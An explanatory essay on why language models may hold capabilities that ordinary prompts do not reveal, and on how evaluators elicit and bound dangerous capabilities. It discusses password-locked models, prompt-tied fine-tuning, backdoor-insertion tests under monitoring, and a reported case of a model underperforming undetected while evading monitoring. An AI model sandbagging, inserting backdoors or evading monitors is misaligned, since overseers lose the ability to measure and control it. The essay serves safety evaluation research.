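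For retrieval to help, the model must also have practiced using context. When the training data had no examples of this, the models with retrieval scored only about 12 percent on reversals and 6 percent on codebooks. Retrieval helped less in mazes, where the model had to plan a long route to an object that had never been its goal. The retrieval system in these tests also always found the right document, which a real search may not do.

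Models can answer some questions they weren't trained on without a fix such as retrieval, by guessing from associations in the training data. If all the birds in the data have wings, a model can guess that an eagle has wings even if it never read that. Models without retrieval did fairly well on reversals when the data contained such associations, and worse when Lampinen and colleagues reduced them. All these models were small and trained from scratch.

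### Recall in the largest models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for similar failures in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. The best models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when asked directly and not allowed to reason first.

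The scoring rules account for some of that gap. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it answered all four questions about the fact correctly. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of succeeding on each test and question, 99 percent of the facts would count as encoded but only 66 percent as known.

The comparison between directions is fairer, because each direction had two questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts in the direction of the original text and 74 percent in reverse. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, so for these facts direction matters more than phrasing. How often people visit the page containing a fact also matters. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited, but it recalled only 63.3 percent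 and 84.6 percent of those encoded facts, respectively.

In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models associate the two names in both directions, but a one-way association could also explain the result. When "Plato" is among the options, the model can check whether Plato taught Aristotle, which is the direction it learned.

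Reasoning before answering cut GPT-5's gap from about 9 points to 2. Reasoning may let the model write down possible answers and check each one in the familiar direction. Calderon and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that reasoning recovered far more encoded facts than unencoded ones.

### Learned before ordinary prompts can reach it

A model may also have an ability that ordinary prompts will activate only after more training. This idea comes from Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, who studied models that generate images. They trained small models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. At regular points in training, they tried three methods:

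- an ordinary prompt, which gives the usual values for "small" and "blue"
- a stronger prompt, which exaggerates the colour, for example by raising its blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green
- an internal intervention, which adds or subtracts the model's own signal for a concept such as "blue"

The stronger prompt and the intervention started working at about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. The ordinary prompt started working at about 8,000 steps, and only in some runs. Park and colleagues therefore divide learning into two phases, in which the model first learns to vary size and colour independently and then learns to connect ordinary prompts to that ability.

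Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, so adding the signal for "blue" wasn't enough on its own to produce the ability. Park and colleagues also took the part of the finished model that processes prompts and inserted it into earlier versions. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods, which suggests that later training had mainly improved the processing of prompts.

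Incomplete descriptions can delay the second phase. When Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in half the captions for red triangles, a stronger prompt for blue triangles worked after about 1,000 training steps, while the ordinary prompt still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In a test with celebrity photographs, ordinary prompts never produced women with hats in 2 million steps, but interventions did.

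### Later tests in language models

Studies of language models support parts of this account. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked the ability to continue a repeated sequence, which depends on attention heads that look at the previous token. In an early version of OLMo-2, these heads had begun to form after 1 billion tokens of training, but the copying ability did not pass the study's threshold until 21 billion. The heads appeared before the ability in every model family tested. But they are only one part of the copying mechanism, so the early model may have been unable to copy under any prompt.

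*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. It measured how well a linear probe and the model's own answers separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored at least 0.99 from step 1,000 in every model. The largest model's own answers started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

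Probes could thus read the information well before it showed in the answers, but interventions didn't bring it out early. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, harmed performance in four, and improved it in one. This conflicts with a simple extension of Park and colleagues' result to language models. It doesn't rule out hidden abilities, because Xun pushed at only one place in the network, and a direction that works for reading information may not work for changing an answer. The early probe scores may also reflect traces of the question's wording that the model couldn't yet use.

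A model can take a long time to become steerable during pretraining. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), adding emotion vectors changed what a model wrote only at later checkpoints. Anger and fear became steerable before surprise, disgust and sadness.

Evidence from finished models is more favourable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one vector b for each layer and added it to the hidden state h for every input:

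h′ = h + b.

Since b never changes, any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the original model's processing. Using b raised average accuracy across 17 tasks and 18 models from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, about the same as a standard adapter with far more trainable parameters. Gröger and colleagues conclude that b only helped the models use abilities they already had.

Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. The vectors can also store new information, since they learned arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables as well as the standard adapter did. The result is good evidence that finished models can do more than their ordinary prompts bring out, but it doesn't show which came first in training.

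### Behaviour tied to a training prompt

Fine-tuning often puts the same instruction in front of every example. The model may then learn to show the behavior in the examples only when that instruction is present. Researchers cause this deliberately when they create password-locked models. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this effect conditionalization. They define a trait as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is substantially stronger with that pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it.

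Training can tie a trait to an instruction in the prompt. Inoculation prompting uses this to teach a model one trait from a set of examples without another. *Inoculation Prompting* describes Spanish examples written in capital letters. If every training prompt says "You always speak in Spanish", the model later writes in capitals but stays in English when that instruction is absent.

In one of their seven set-ups, Riché and Warncke fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 answers that showed two traits, such as being in French and being playful. They suspected that a fixed training instruction might suppress both traits simply because it was missing from the test. They compared training with a neutral instruction, an instruction to be playful, thousands of rewordings of that instruction, and irrelevant text (in another set-up, a fact about Venus). The table counts their ratings of how strongly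 each pattern appeared across the seven set-ups.

| Pattern | Strong | Moderate | Absent or reversed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed irrelevant text suppresses some traits | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A fixed inoculation prompt weakens both the wanted and the unwanted trait | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewording that prompt restores at least some of the wanted trait | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The irrelevant text is the most direct evidence because it doesn't ask for either trait. The exception was the Spanish set-up, where it made the traits carry over better to new kinds of question. Rewording usually brought back some of the unwanted trait as well. Varied wording may not remove every tie, since the markers around a system prompt can also act as a trigger. Each result comes from one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

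Conditionalization explains only part of inoculation prompting's effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation prompts cut broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models. Prompts that requested the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the training prompt was present during testing.

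These studies mostly measure traits, which are propensities rather than abilities. *Augur* (2026) comes closer to measuring an ability. A Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned to judge product and policy decisions got 73 percent of cases right with the prompt used in the finished application and none with a generic one. But the test had only 11 cases, and under the generic prompt the models often named actions outside the five permitted ones. Fine-tuning may have tied only the answer format, and not the model's judgment, to the application's prompt.

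### Which abilities are most at risk

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of failures and a different remedy.

| Explanation | Abilities likely to be context-bounded | What should help | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalization | Those practised mostly in one language or format, especially if other forms look very different | More training in the weak form; parallel text only sometimes | Models up to about 1 billion weights, mostly on artificial copies of English |
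| One-way learning | Recall of rare facts, or of facts stated in only one order | The fact in the prompt, or reasoning first | Frontier models for the failures; small models for most of the explanation |
| Learning before access | New combinations of familiar concepts, and concepts that training captions often leave out | A stronger prompt, an internal push or further training | Small image generators; mixed results in language models |
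| Conditionalization | Whatever fine-tuning taught under one fixed prompt | The original prompt, or retraining with varied prompts | Fine-tuned language models, mostly for traits |

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer tax questions under one system prompt, but the model then does badly in the company's public chatbot. If it does well again when the company restores the original system prompt, conditionalization is a good candidate explanation. If it still fails but can answer once the relevant rule is in the prompt, it can probably apply the rule but not recall it for that question. If it fails only on questions in Spanish, even with the original prompt, the company could fine-tune it on more English examples. If its English answers then improve but its Spanish answers improve little or not at all, that would point to compartmentalization.

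## What would show that a model lacks a capability?

A model that learned a skill under one fixed prompt will look incapable to a tester who doesn't know that prompt. One success in a reasonable context shows that a model has an ability, as long as luck and leaked answers are unlikely explanations. But failures in many contexts show only that few contexts like those tested elicit it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, illustrates this asymmetry. Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra without access to the public internet and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, and it developed working attacks on a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel. The browser attack took 29 hours against a build that lacked some protections,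 and another 12 hours against the official release, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The two groups may have used different targets, so we can't tell which difference in the set-up mattered, but Astra's failures in Irregular's tests didn't prove that it lacked the ability.

Successes need checking too. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. The run shows that it could attack the program, but provides no evidence that it could exploit the intended flaw.

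### What 60 failures rule out

Suppose a tester draws n contexts at random from a stated range, tries the task once in each, and sees only failures. If the model would succeed in a share p of the contexts, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3/n when n is large.

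| Failures, with no success | Upper bound on the share of successful contexts |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to tasks. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. Even if those seven were a random sample of such challenges, the result would be compatible with Astra solving about a third of all such challenges.

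A bound of 4.9 percent gives little assurance that a patient user will fail. If 4.9 percent of contexts succeed, someone who tries 60 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that does. A determined user can do better than random by improving the prompts that nearly worked. Random sampling can also miss a capability entirely, as with the password-locked models, because thousands of ordinary prompts would almost certainly never include the password. The bound also applies only to the range of contexts that the tester sampled, so 60 failures in English don't limit how often the model might succeed in Swahili.

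The bound depends on the number of contexts, not the number of attempts. If the 60 failed attempts were spread over only six contexts, with ten in each, the upper bound on the share of contexts where the model can succeed rises to 39 percent. But a single attempt per context can miss an unreliable ability. If the model succeeds only half the time in contexts where it can succeed at all, such contexts could still make up nearly 10 percent of the range after one failure in each of 60 contexts. On another of Irregular's test suites, for example, Astra solved nine of ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59 percent.

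### When elicitation gives an upper bound

A company that wants to call a model safe because it lacks an ability needs an upper bound on what the model could do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out four steps for finding one:

1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (deliberate weaknesses) that a coding model might put into a company's software.
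2. Build a substitute task, such as programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors while other software monitors it.
3. Elicit the best performance on that task. Here a red team, people who play the attacker, prompts the model to carry out promising attacks.
4. Use the results to estimate a bound for the real deployment.

When the danger comes from users, the red team must be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Redwood Research argues that 100 full-time contractors would probably outmatch the lone attackers they represent. This holds only while conditions stay the same, but a developer that keeps its model's weights secure can repeat the tests as prompting and training methods improve. Once a developer publishes the weights, no red team can stand in for the whole research community.

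It is harder to show that the model itself won't do better in use than in the test. Testers can prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests without refusing. The result is an upper bound on performance in use only if they have listed every plausible reason the model might underperform, the helpful-only training has removed most of these reasons, and the rest are unlikely to apply.

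Developers can probably remove a model's reluctance to do harm by including some dangerous tasks in the training. Its tendency to imitate people is harder to remove. A model asked to fool a monitoring tool may write what a person would write, instead of working out what would fool the tool. Redwood Research thought models at the time were incapable of targeted deliberate underperformance, but OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The list of reasons for failure may also be incomplete. Before researchers found that adding meaningless filler to a prompt can help, few people would have thought to list its absence as a reason.

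The alternative is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and test it on similar ones. This also depends on three assumptions, each of which could be disputed.

*Any underperformance on the test tasks also occurs on the training tasks.* Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model is reluctant to do only one task, and that task is in the test half, training never addresses the reluctance. Training on that task would fix this, but might teach the model an ability it didn't have.

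*Training penalises underperformance.* This fails if the people who write examples or grade answers can't recognise the model's best work. Copying people can even make a model worse. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people might remove a useful strategy. Reinforcement learning can search for better strategies, but there may be too many to explore. These problems matter more now that models outperform experts on some tests. Astra scored 56 percent on a set of virology questions, where OpenAI puts the 80th-percentile expert score at 31 percent.

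Penalising underperformance during training may not remove it. Good examples are hard to produce, so there may be too few. Rare failures also have little effect on training. If a model underperforms on one task in 1,000 and this adds 2 bits to its loss on that task, its average loss rises by only 0.002 bits. Redwood Research adds that some abilities may not come directly from training. For example, a future model might be able to learn on the job for a month by generalising from shorter periods, even though developers have no practical way to train it over a whole month.

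There is also a good argument that fine-tuning should usually work. If a test differs only slightly from real use, the model needs little information to perform as well on the test as it does in real use, and a few examples may supply it. The password experiments support this, but researchers planted the failures in them. Such experiments can check whether fine-tuning recovers a level of performance that someone has already observed, but not how much better the model could do.

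Failure on an easier part of a task can be better evidence that a model lacks a capability than failure on the whole task. OpenAI asked Astra to predict how single changes to a well-studied protein affect its function, after showing it measurements for about half of the changes. Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. Designing a new protein is a more open-ended problem, so OpenAI takes a low score as a sign of limited design ability. The inference fails if a model can design proteins without this skill, for instance by using specialised software.

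### What evaluators and companies require

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's Code of Practice, sets requirements for testing the most advanced models. Companies must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse a model, as well as the tools and software they expect to be used with it. Testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. They also need engineers to look for software bugs and refusals that lower scores. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

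Companies don't have to sign the Code, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that regulators presume signatories comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the Act's rules for these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes similar practices in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its testers use prompts that break a task into steps, give models tools such as a command line, pick the best of several answers, and have groups of models criticise one another. They vary the effort to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing power. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would,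 so a test without them can greatly underestimate what a model can do.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, also calls for proper elicitation, along with consistent procedures across models, suitable baselines and allowance for statistical uncertainty. One fixed prompt may suit some models better than others, so a tester can instead put the same effort into finding a good prompt for each model.

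Companies' commitments vary widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies on whether they give reasons to believe that the company's elicitation efforts match those of likely attackers.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | 50% |
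| Amazon | 25% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% |

No company scored above 50 percent on explaining how it accounts for later improvements in prompting, tools or fine-tuning, and seven scored 10 percent or less. These scores involve judgment and rate written policies rather than practice.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' reports on their models. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba may have done this work without reporting it, but without a description, outsiders can't judge how strongly a low score suggests that a model lacks a capability. Even OpenAI, which listed its methods for GPT-5, didn't always specify which tests used them.

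Independent testing could fill some of these gaps, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. A model's failure under those conditions is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

### Testers compared with real users

The Astra tests show how elicitation in a current evaluation compares with what a capable attacker might do.

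| | Tests of GPT-6 Astra | A determined, skilled user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | In the browser and kernel tests, a goal with no expert hints | Expert guidance throughout |
| Tools | Web access and debuggers in OpenAI's expert tests; no public internet in Irregular's | Any tools the user can obtain or build |
| Attempts | Five per flaw on ExploitBench; up to four per challenge on a reverse-engineering test | As many as time and money allow |
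| Training | Helpful-only versions in some biology tests | Fine-tuning of any kind, if the user has the weights |

The test results may be better than most users could get, since few could run 64 helper agents for 41 hours and fewer still have a model that doesn't refuse. But the results may also understate what an expert could do with the model, because OpenAI's experts withheld their knowledge to test what Astra could do alone. In ordinary security research, a person steers the model towards promising targets and away from dead ends.

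Refusals can also hide an ability. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3 percent, below the threshold of 80. When OpenAI counted refusals and incomplete safe answers as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. These scores imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 errors. Excluding the 16 would give 38/44, or 86 percent. Either adjustment puts Astra above the threshold, so the original score reflected its tendency to refuse. On another laboratory test, the same adjustment raised the score only from 41 to 45 percent, still below the threshold of 54, so refusals don't explain that low score.

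A very low score can point to a problem with the test. Astra and a helpful-only model both scored zero on choosing which of five candidate proteins binds to a target, although the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent. Each set contained exactly one correct protein, so a random pick would be right 20 percent of the time. OpenAI hadn't told the models how many were correct, and they may have named several or none. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that the models know nothing about protein binding, and OpenAI is retiring the test.

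Helpful-only versions of a model, which lack safety training, make it easier to separate inability from refusal. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that a helpful-only version fell well short of running an influence campaign on its own, and that the fully trained model continued to refuse. If someone removed the safety training, only the lack of ability would still offer protection.

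OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on Astra's abilities, because further prompting, fine-tuning or time could reveal more. Counting refusals as successes corrects for only one source of underperformance. Yet OpenAI also concludes that Astra is below its Critical threshold for biology. Such a conclusion needs an upper bound, so it is justified only if the model falls short of the threshold by more than better elicitation could add. In an early study of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested adding a safety margin for such gains.

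The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* argues that weak elicitation is acceptable early on, as long as developers run the full evaluation by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This saves effort on models clearly far below the threshold. Near the threshold, however, weak elicitation may hide the progress that should trigger the full evaluation. In a close case in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

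### Danger and reliability

A model's best score is the relevant one for judging how dangerous it is, but the model's success alone may not be the right measure. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* for measuring how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. A model that can't complete an attack by itself may still help an expert past a difficult step. A successful attack may also overstate the danger if a search engine would help a person almost as much as the model does.

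For reliability, the typical case matters more, or the worst case if a single error would be serious. Ordinary users aren't searching for a prompt that makes the model fail, so a random sample of their requests is a fair test. The same bound applies with successes and failures swapped. If the model succeeds on all 60 sampled requests, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails on no more than about 5 percent of similar requests. A service that handles 10,000 requests a day could still have nearly 500 failures a day. Lowering that limit to about ten would take some 3,000 tests without a failure, and even that wouldn't cover people who try to make the model fail.
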